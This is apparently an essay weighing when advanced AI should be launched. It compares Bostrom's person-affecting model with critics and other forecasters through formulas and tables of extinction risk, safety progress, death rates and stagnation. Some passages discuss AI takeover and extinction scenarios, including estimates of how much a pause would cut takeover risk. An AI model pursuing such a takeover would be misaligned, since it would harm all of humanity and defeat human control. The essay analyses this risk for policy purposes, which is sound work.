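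The second effect is stronger if life after AI is good enough. For a risk of 50%, a 3% time preference lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if AI only makes life longer. If AI also makes life ten times as good, the same time preference shortens the delay from 9.1 to 4.1 years. In Bostrom's formula, time preference starts to shorten the delay once life after AI is about 1.2 times as good as life today if safety improves by 10% a year, or about 3.4 times as good if safety improves by only 1% a year.

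The prospect of better lives after AI shortens the delay only up to a point, because it also makes it more worthwhile to raise the chance of surviving to enjoy them. With a 3% time preference and an initial risk of 50%, people should wait at least 3.6 years, however good life after AI would be.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and the last row of the table accounts for this caution. Bostrom uses a mild version, based on health economics research, in which a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable. Someone who thought 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should never accept a risk above 50%, even if the alternative were never to have AI.

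The death rate matters more than most of these adjustments, and Bostrom's figure makes short delays look too harmful. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. Many people are young, and most of them will not die for decades. If the death rate is 0.8% and all years count equally, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If safety improves by 50% a year, the correction is smaller, and the best delay rises from 2.6 to 4.3 years.

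### The old, the sick and the poor

People alive today do not all have the same interest in faster AI development. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should favour an immediate launch at any risk up to 48%. If the risk starts at 20%, someone with sixty years left should wait about four years, until it falls to 13%. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from AI.

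Many policymakers give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because the old and the sick have little time to wait for safer AI. Poor people also tend to have less time left. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but does not close it.

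The conclusion changes under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living past about seventy adds little to a life. A person of eighty has already had most of what life offers, while a child could lose nearly all of it in an AI catastrophe. The best delay is therefore much longer on this view.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left. But it gives little reason to think they would gamble it on a chance of living for centuries, since most would give up so little of it for better health.

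Differences in age could also make a delay hard to end. The people who decide when to launch AI are usually neither very old nor very sick, so it may be in their interest to wait. By the time they are old, younger people may have replaced them and may also prefer to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

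### How much depends on very long lives

Some readers find the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, so the next table applies Bostrom's formula, with his 2.5% death rate, to other figures. The risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Average remaining life after successful AI | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 11 years |
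| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 1 million years | Over 99.9% | 5 months |

The best delay barely changes if the extra life is longer than 1,400 years, but it changes a lot if the extra life is much shorter. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, people should still accept a 20% risk rather than never have AI, but they should first wait eleven years for the risk to fall. Supporters of an early launch therefore need to show that AI would do far more than cure today's main diseases.

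They also need to show that the gains would be widespread. An average of 200 more years of life could mean that everyone lives that long, or that 12% of people live another 1,400 years and the rest gain nothing. The best delay in this model is the same in both cases, but in the second, most people would have taken the risk for somebody else's benefit.

Medical progress that does not depend on advanced AI would weaken the case for speed. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then be best to launch AI in 50 years, because that wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would today. One critic complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case without estimating its probability. The complaint is fair because the best delay depends heavily on that probability. But a slowdown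 in ordinary medical research, like the one Bloom and colleagues measured, would make such a breakthrough less likely.

### Barnett's case for looking at the near term

In January 2026 Matthew Barnett argued that people should judge the timing of AI mainly by its effects on people alive today. He doubts that anybody can predict how faster or slower AI development would affect future people, though he does not say they are unimportant. Even with plenty of data, experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over twenty or thirty years, so claims about millions or billions of years deserve very little trust. Nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years, and Barnett thinks the argument for a harmful delay in AI has the same structure.

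The distant future is hard to predict, which is a good reason to ignore most claims about it. Extinction is an exception, because if people die out this century, there will be none in a million years. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Oliver Habryka points out that governments plan badly for the long term because of this unpredictability, and that extinction is one of the few events with predictable long-term effects.

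Barnett replies that an asteroid could leave the Earth with no intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and might settle the stars. The loss would then be eight billion lives, not Bostrom's 10^23. This argument works only if a future run by AI would be nearly as valuable as one run by people, and there is little reason to expect that. Barnett also says that supporters of delay must show that it would permanently improve the future instead of merely postponing the same AI-run world. A delay that allowed people to build AI they could control would meet that requirement.

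Barnett also argues that an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to help everyone. If it could design the molecular machines that feature in some extinction scenarios, it could presumably cure ageing too. He is right that the danger and the benefit both come from the system's power, but people get the benefit only if the system does what they want. Waiting until they can rely on that would delay the cure but not rule it out.

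Even if only people now alive count, Barnett's preference for speed depends on his low estimate of the risk. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total is about 620 million, or 8% of people now alive. To save more lives than are lost, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points, or slightly less because some of those people would have died anyway in a failed AI launch. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, a ten-year delay lowers a 20% risk by 13 points, which is enough to justify it, but lowers a 5% risk by only 3 points, which is too little.

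Barnett thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. In his view, people made aircraft, cars and anaesthesia safer mainly by using them widely and fixing the problems that appeared. This argument is strong for failures that people survive, but much weaker for a failure that kills everyone the first time it happens.

### What people want, and what they agree to

The mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's approach reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it measures only how long and how well people live, although they also care about other things. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and that few would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

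Bostrom thinks people's wishes for their families may roughly cancel out. An old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of a parent. But Bostrom considers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström also cares about future generations, and many people want humanity to survive beyond their own lifetimes.

Readers who debated Bostrom's paper online disagreed about how strong that wish is. Habryka argued that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everybody became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Another commenter replied that birth rates are falling almost everywhere and that people keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite the consequences. The commenter also cited a survey in which participants,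 when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on the present population than on problems such as nuclear waste.

The evidence suggests that most people care somewhat about humanity's survival and much more about themselves and their families. The person-affecting view does not fit those attitudes exactly, because it gives humanity's survival no weight of its own. The view counts every living person equally, so Habryka is unfair to compare it to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. But it does imply that the end of humanity would be no loss if everyone now alive had a long and happy life first.

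Habryka has a stronger objection. He says that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. For example, suppose that people with 40 years left could try an elixir with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. This raises their expected remaining life to 53.6 years, so by this reasoning they should accept a risk of up to 25% that the elixir kills everybody. With a 3% annual time preference, the limit falls below 1%. The objection is therefore decisive against simply adding up expected years, but much weaker against Bostrom's models with time preference.

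Consent is a separate problem, because whoever launches advanced AI chooses for everyone, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation. Häggström finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that people can study a trade-off without deciding who should make the choice. Patients also need to know the odds before they can agree to surgery. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate. That may be true, but it is a reason to improve those processes, especially if the people running them would personally gain from an early launch.

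The need for consent is not always a reason to delay. If a young majority votes to wait, old people who would have accepted the risk of faster development may die as a result. Häggström's proposal would make the decision more legitimate, but people who did not agree to it could still be harmed.

Häggström also suspects Bostrom of recommending speed while leaving himself a way to deny it. Bostrom's title refers to "existing people", and he says clearly that he has left future generations for later work. But he also compares, without qualification, developing superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition, and readers could easily take this as his overall judgement. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, predicted that people would quote the slogans and forget the assumptions. This criticism is about how Bostrom presents his results, which can still be correct for someone who accepts those assumptions.

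### Acting without knowing which view is right

In his replies to critics, Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggests it could have a place in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view gets seats according to how plausible it seems.

The parliament is an alternative to adding up the lives that each view counts. Someone who gave the total view only a 1% chance of being right would still multiply that 1% by 10^23 or more possible lives. The result would far exceed the eight billion people alive today, so they would act as if the total view were certain. In a parliament, a view with 1% of the seats has little influence, however many lives it counts.

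A simple way to combine the total and person-affecting views is to score each outcome from 0 to 1 on both and take a weighted average. The score is the chance that humanity survives on the total view, and average life expectancy divided by 1,400 years on the person-affecting view. The next table uses Bostrom's death rates, a background risk of 0.1% a year, and an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

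| Weight on humanity's survival | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 19% |
| 10% | 1.5 years | 17% |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 10% |
| 90% | 21 years | 2.3% |
| 100% | 29 years | 0.9% |

Someone who gives the two views equal weight should therefore wait more than six years. The most extreme views are 28 years apart, but a compromise only slightly lowers the life expectancy of people now alive, which changes very little near the best launch date. If they wait five years instead of eight months, their life expectancy falls by about 2%, from 1,121 to 1,094 years, while the risk at launch falls from 19% to 12%.

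One commenter on Bostrom's paper tested the same idea by asking how long people should wait if they would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to eleven years, and the risk at launch drops to about 6%. If people would sacrifice half, the delay is at least 28 years for every combination of initial risk and safety progress in Bostrom's basic table. The commenter notes that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety does not improve during the delay.

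The two sides of a moral parliament could also bargain. For those who care about humanity's survival, almost the only downside of a delay is background risk, so they could offer something to people who might die waiting, such as money for research on ageing. Some commenters suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would make a longer delay better for people now alive, although hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. Faster safety research would also help both sides, because it would lower the risk of extinction without making anyone wait longer.

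## How each side's conclusion follows from its numbers

Binder's rule gives the best time to launch advanced AI when the only danger of waiting is some other catastrophe. It leaves out stagnation, which many people who want AI sooner worry about most. Applying a rule that includes stagnation to both sides' numbers shows which of their disagreements change the answer.

### Adding stagnation to the rule

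The version below is an illustration, not a published model. Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as

λP ÷ (1 − P) > h + sL

The left side is the gain from a year of extra safety work, divided by the chance that a launch today would go well. The right side is the loss, which now includes the chance s that the delay turns into lasting stagnation, as well as the background risk h. The chance s is weighted by L, the share of the future's value that stagnation would destroy.

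Suppose h is 0.1% and L is 80%. A year of waiting then loses 0.18% if s is 0.1%, and 0.9% if s is 1%. But if people would lose only extra income from stagnation, L might be 14%, and the loss would be 0.24% even with s at 1%. So arguments about how much wealth is worth and whether future people count affect the rule mainly through L.

The rule overstates the loss from stagnation because it compares a stagnant world with a successful launch, and a real launch might fail. The exact version replaces L with (L − P) ÷ (1 − P). This makes little difference when L is close to 100%, but a lot when L is small. If L is 14% and P is 20%, a stagnant world scores 86 out of 100 and launching now scores 80, so even a permanent delay would be better than launching now.

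The rule also compares launching now only with launching a year later. Suppose AI risk is 20%, waiting loses 0.7% a year, and safety work lowers the risk by 1% of its level each year. Suppose also that in three years researchers will make a discovery that halves the risk. The rule favours launching at once in each of those years, even though launching now has an 80% chance of success and waiting for the discovery has an 88% chance.

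Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on three things: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. The rule has a term only for safety progress. It assumes that people know P and can stop and restart development whenever they like, but at present they can do neither.

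Finally, the rule, like Binder's, assigns no value to the years people live before the launch, and it leaves out the possible political effects of a pause. Barnett worries that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free. Greenblatt has answered that a sudden leap in AI would concentrate power much more than a slowdown of a year or two would.

### Four sets of numbers

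The next table applies the rule to four combinations of values. Small changes in someone's beliefs can shift the recommendation from waiting for years to launching immediately.

| Situation | P | λ | Yearly loss from waiting | Yearly gain from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI risk | 20% | 10% | 0.7% | 2.5% | Wait about 11 years, until P is about 6% |
| Low AI risk | 3% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.3% | Launch now |
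| Slow safety progress | 20% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.25% | Launch now |
| High AI risk, little danger in waiting | 35% | 10% | 0.1% | 5.4% | Wait about 34 years, until P is about 0.9% |

The loss of 0.7% a year is Alexander's 50% chance of ruin in a century without AI, expressed as a yearly rate. The calculation treats steep decline as equal to extinction, so it needs no separate term for stagnation. If only half of that 50% is a chance of irrecoverable ruin, the best delay at moderate AI risk rises from 11 years to about 19.

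The next table shows how far one value would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse each result.

| Situation | P would have to be | λ would have to be | Yearly loss would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI risk | Below 6% | Below 2.8% | Above 2.5% |
| Low AI risk | Above 6% | Above about 20% | Below 0.3% |
| Slow safety progress | Above 41% | Above 2.8% | Below 0.25% |
| High AI risk, little danger in waiting | Below 0.9% | Below 0.2% | Above 5.4% |

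At moderate AI risk, the case for waiting is most vulnerable to doubts about λ, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. So little is known about this rate that someone could reasonably believe it is only 2% a year. Few people would believe in a yearly loss above 2.5%, since that would mean humanity had less than a one in twelve chance of lasting a century without AI.

The conclusion is much harder to reverse in the last situation. Even if safety research were ten times slower, the gain from waiting would still be about five times the loss.

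For someone who cares only about people now alive, the main loss from waiting is ordinary deaths. If Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year replaces the 0.7%, the gain and loss from waiting are equal at moderate AI risk, so the rule favours neither a short delay nor an immediate launch. Bostrom's formula favours waiting about eight months, because it also counts the years people live while they wait. It favours an immediate launch if safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year, but still favours waiting about six years if the AI risk is 35% and safety improves by 10% a year.

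The world's actual death rate is 0.8% a year, close to Alexander's 0.7%. Putting 0.8% into his formula gives about 11 years at moderate AI risk, the same as in the table. Someone who cares only about the living and someone who fears the collapse of civilisation could therefore choose almost the same launch date for entirely different reasons.

### Why 20% against 50% does not favour haste

Building AI as fast as possible isn't necessarily best, even though Alexander's 20% risk from AI is well below his 50% risk from a century without it. The table shows why, using the same values as before: an AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and a loss from waiting of 0.7% a year.

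| Delay | AI risk at launch | Chance of getting through the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 year | 18% | 99.3% | 81.4% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 96.6% | 85.2% |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 92.6% | 86.8% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| Forever | None | 50% after a century, and still falling | None in the long run |

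Launching now, with a 20% risk, is far better than never launching, with a 50% risk, which is a good argument against a permanent ban. But the 50% builds up over a hundred years, so a one-year delay adds only 0.7 percentage points, and it lowers the AI risk by two percentage points. To argue for haste, someone would have to compare the risk of launching now with the risk of launching slightly later.

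On these numbers, even a thirty-year delay has about the same chance of success as no delay. The thirty years come from a forecasting tool that Alexander tried out in his 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. The tool predicted the singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world, for 2040, and the most drastic limits on computing power he could enter pushed it back only to 2070.

Alexander also expects stagnation and political decay to take a few generations to reach a crisis. If so, the early years of a delay carry less risk than the 0.7% average. In the extreme case where all the danger came after the first fifty years, people could use those years for safety work without lowering humanity's chance of survival.

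Hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute over slowing AI down proposes a world without it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes both camps as wanting progress that is very fast by historical standards. The signers of the July letter mostly want to avoid a further enormous acceleration. Daniel Eth, a forecaster quoted in the article, compares their request to asking someone not to attach a rocket engine to a car already travelling at 65 miles an hour.

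In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that economic growth of about 10% a year, similar to China's at its fastest, seemed good to him. Income would then double about every seven years, so a world that held AI-driven growth to that rate would be far from stagnation. He thinks the growth of 50% or 100% a year that AI might bring would leave institutions too little time to make decisions.

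The comparison with a world that never gets AI would become relevant again if even a short pause were likely to become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that it might. On this view, AI advances quickly because investors keep spending more, and much of that spending depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, and the money would be hard to bring back. AI would then improve only as fast as computer chips do.

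Most of this kind of risk comes from starting a pause and little from prolonging it, so it does not fit the rule well. At moderate AI risk, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it destroys the future's value through permanent stagnation is below about 1.8%. For an eleven-year pause the limit is about 7.8%, because the longer pause does more to make AI safe. So if starting a pause is dangerous in itself, people should either pause for long enough to gain a lot or not pause at all.

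But the argument fits a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving, AI becomes cheaper to build every year, and eventually someone will find it profitable to resume development. Investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times they came back. The delay would be permanent only if the economy stagnated so badly that chips stopped improving too.

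Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who wants AI development to slow down now, doubts that a pause would have this effect. According to Tom Reed's account of a podcast interview, Irving points out that businesses are far from making full use of existing models. They could spend years putting those models to use, which would keep the economy growing during a pause. That seems right for a pause of a few years, but it is less reassuring for one of several decades, because businesses would eventually run out of new uses for the same models.

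### How the numbers fit real positions

The next table applies the rule to the positions of several people in the debate. The values of λ are all assumed, not taken from these people, and other assumed values are marked. The policies are the ones they actually support.

| Person | P | λ | Yearly loss from waiting | Result of the rule | Policy they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 4% | 1% (assumed) | 0.8% (assumed, from the world's death rate) | Launch now | Accelerate |
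| Alexander, 2023 | 20% | 10% (assumed) | 0.7% (assumed to be a total loss) | Wait about 11 years | Short, carefully designed pauses |
| MacAskill, 2022 | 9% (inferred) | 10% (assumed) | 0.1% to 1.1% (assumed) | Unclear | Undecided |
| MacAskill, more recently | 1% to 10% | 10% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) | Wait, unless P is close to 1% | Perhaps slightly faster now, slower later |
| Lifland | 35% | 10% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) | Wait about 34 years | Pause as soon as possible |
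| Yudkowsky and Soares | 95% (assumed, for "almost certain") | 1% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) | Wait more than 200 years | A ban with no end date |

Barnett has estimated a roughly 4% chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years, and he doubts that a one-year pause would lower it much. At a 4% risk, waiting saves more lives than it loses only if safety work lowers the risk by about 19% a year.

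In a discussion with Barnett, Greenblatt put the same chance at about 6%, so they hardly differ on extinction and disagree mostly about what a pause could achieve. Greenblatt imagines AI going from the level of human researchers to far beyond it in less than a year. Developers would have a few months for the most important safety work, and might spend 7% of their effort on it. A two-year pause could give them about ten times as long, with perhaps 70% of their effort on safety. Greenblatt thinks this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by half, or perhaps by a third.

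If such a pause halved the 4% risk Barnett estimates, it would save about 2% of the people now alive, while about 1.6% would die of ordinary causes during the two years. Barnett should then narrowly support it. If it cut the risk by a third, it would save about 1.3%, and he should oppose it. His conclusion therefore depends both on AI risk being low and on a pause doing little to reduce it.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Barnett gives an example of a good delay, which removes ten points of risk in one year, and a bad one, which removes one point in ten years. At moderate AI risk, the first year of waiting removes two points, which falls between his examples. He could accept such a delay without contradicting what he has said about how to weigh the costs, but he would have to change his mind about P and λ.

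**Alexander.** The rule supports Alexander's preference for pauses unless λ is below 2.8%. His 2023 post offers weak evidence that λ is higher. The few alignment researchers he had asked said they still had plenty to learn from GPT-4, then the best model, so they did not need stronger models to make progress.

The length of pause he prefers depends on other countries. He would consider a strong pause if they joined, and otherwise a weaker one that did not let hostile countries catch up. The 11-year figure in the table leaves out competitors, so it is the longest pause his numbers could justify, not a forecast of what he would choose.

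**MacAskill.** MacAskill's 2022 numbers explain his indecision well. They imply an AI risk of about 9% if somebody builds advanced AI, so waiting a year gains about 1%. If a delay almost never becomes permanent, waiting a year loses about 0.1%, and waiting is clearly better. If s is 1% and stagnation would destroy nearly all the future's value, waiting a year loses 1.1%, and launching is slightly better. He had no firm view of s, so he couldn't tell which option was better.

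More recently, in online comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wdmacaskill mentions an AI risk of 1% to 10%, depending on how people define it. He says he is fairly agnostic about speed but leans towards thinking faster development now is mildly good. This seems to contradict the rule, which favours waiting at a risk of 10%.

MacAskill values some years of safety work more than others. He thinks that if the period of very rapid progress started earlier, it would last longer, because developers would have less computing power. He also thinks society would notice the danger sooner. Bostrom's illustrative rates show how this could work. If safety improves by 5% a year now, losing six months of safety work leaves the risk about 2.5% higher. If safety improves by 70% a year once researchers have an advanced system to study, one extra month at that stage lowers the risk by about 9.5%. At these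 rates, reaching that stage six months earlier would be worthwhile if it made the stage even a month longer.

Nobody knows whether it would. The argument also weakens as the rapid period approaches, because less time is left to speed up the earlier stages. AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI, so this reason for speed may soon stop applying, if it hasn't already.

MacAskill does want to slow the rapid period itself. In a working note published by Forethought, he proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel decides the period has begun. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI and other new technologies. They could extend the pause if they needed more time.

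The rule strongly favours such a month if AI risk is near the top of MacAskill's range. With P at 10%, λ at 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the month removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. With P at 1%, it removes about as much as it adds. MacAskill concedes that the plan would not help if AI advanced dramatically within days or weeks, or if the leading country were less than a month ahead of its rivals.

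No plausible change to a single value would reverse Lifland's conclusion. He puts the overall risk at 35%, or 44% if somebody builds advanced AI. Using the higher figure would lengthen the best delay by only about two years. Caring only about people now alive would shorten the delay considerably, but at 35% risk the best delay would still be about six years.

The rule doesn't account for what happens if a rival refuses to stop. That is a bigger problem for Lifland than any of the numbers in it, and it is why he wants an agreement with China.

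**Yudkowsky and Soares.** When disaster is almost certain, even very small improvements in safety make waiting worthwhile. At a risk of 95% and a yearly loss of 0.1%, λ needs to be only about 0.005% to justify waiting. But if λ were zero, the rule would favour an immediate launch, because it ignores the value of life before launch. So Yudkowsky and Soares's support for a ban must depend partly on the value of life in a world without advanced AI.

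Bostrom's formula does count those years, but only for people now alive. If safety never improves, launching is the better choice by this formula at a risk of 95%, but never launching is better at 99%. "Almost certain" would therefore have to mean a risk above about 97% to justify a permanent ban. Anyone who also values future generations living without AI would accept a ban at a lower risk.

A ban on AI with no end date need not be meant to last forever. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says he would eventually welcome a superintelligence that people could steer. A reliable way to steer one would therefore remove the main reason for the ban. But governments might not lift it even then, and the size of s depends on whether they would.

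MacAskill shares some of their worry but rejects a ban lasting decades. He doubts anyone can be confident that all other safety work won't be enough, especially if AI systems help with it. He also fears that people who believe only such a ban could work will decide the situation is hopeless and stop trying.

### Why the values tend to move together

Changing one value at a time shows which ones matter, but a new belief about AI usually changes several. Someone who expects powerful AI soon will think stagnation is less likely, because AI would speed up progress before growth had time to fade. They will often also set P higher, because there is less time to prepare.

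In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation at 35%, at a time when he doubted that transformative AI would arrive this century. By 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Someone who now quotes the 35% figure while also expecting human-level AI within a few years is combining forecasts based on very different expectations about when AI will arrive.

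With an AI risk of 3% and a yearly loss from waiting of 0.7%, the rule favours launching now. Suppose someone comes to expect AI soon, raises their estimate of the AI risk to 20%, and lowers the yearly loss to 0.1% because they think a short delay is much less dangerous. The best delay is then 29 years, compared with 11 if they had raised only the AI risk.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, because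 a thief might not slow down even if the danger became obvious.

His 50% applies to development at full speed and is not a fixed property of the technology, so it is risky to use as P when choosing between launching now and launching later. A slower approach might lower P even without extra safety research, because people would have time to notice problems and stop.

Someone could expect powerful AI as early as Kokotajlo does and still have a low P. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives a chance of more than 50% that rapid self-improvement produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. They also disagreed about how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present ones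 mostly seem nice.

One reader suggested to Barnett that people could speed up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down general-purpose models. Barnett replied that specialised tools would not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects the big gains to come from general-purpose agents that can do many kinds of work, and accepts that what makes them useful also makes them risky. Anyone who counts on AI to transform the economy therefore can't also assume it will be too weak to do much harm.

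A frightening accident could raise P and s together, because it might both strengthen the case for a pause and make the pause harder to end. Alexander thinks governments will probably not tolerate the harsh measures that a very long pause would require, unless AI does something extreme, such as launching nuclear weapons, and governments overreact.

Enforcement creates a similar link between s and λ. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a plan in which countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and may later use it for a worldwide halt. A delay does little for safety if it binds only careful developers. Stopping everyone would achieve more, but the same controls could keep AI banned for much longer than anyone intended.

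The stronger pause can still be better. Suppose AI risk is 20%, background risk is 0.1% a year, and lasting stagnation would destroy all the future's value. A weak pause lowers AI risk by 1% a year and has a hardening risk of 0.1% a year, so each year gains 0.25% and loses 0.2% to background and hardening risk combined. A strong pause lowers AI risk by 10% a year and has a hardening risk of 1% a year, so each year gains 2.5% and loses 1.1%. The net gain in the first year is 1.4% for the strong pause and 0.05% for the weak one, nearly thirty times as much, even though the strong pause is much more likely to end in stagnation.
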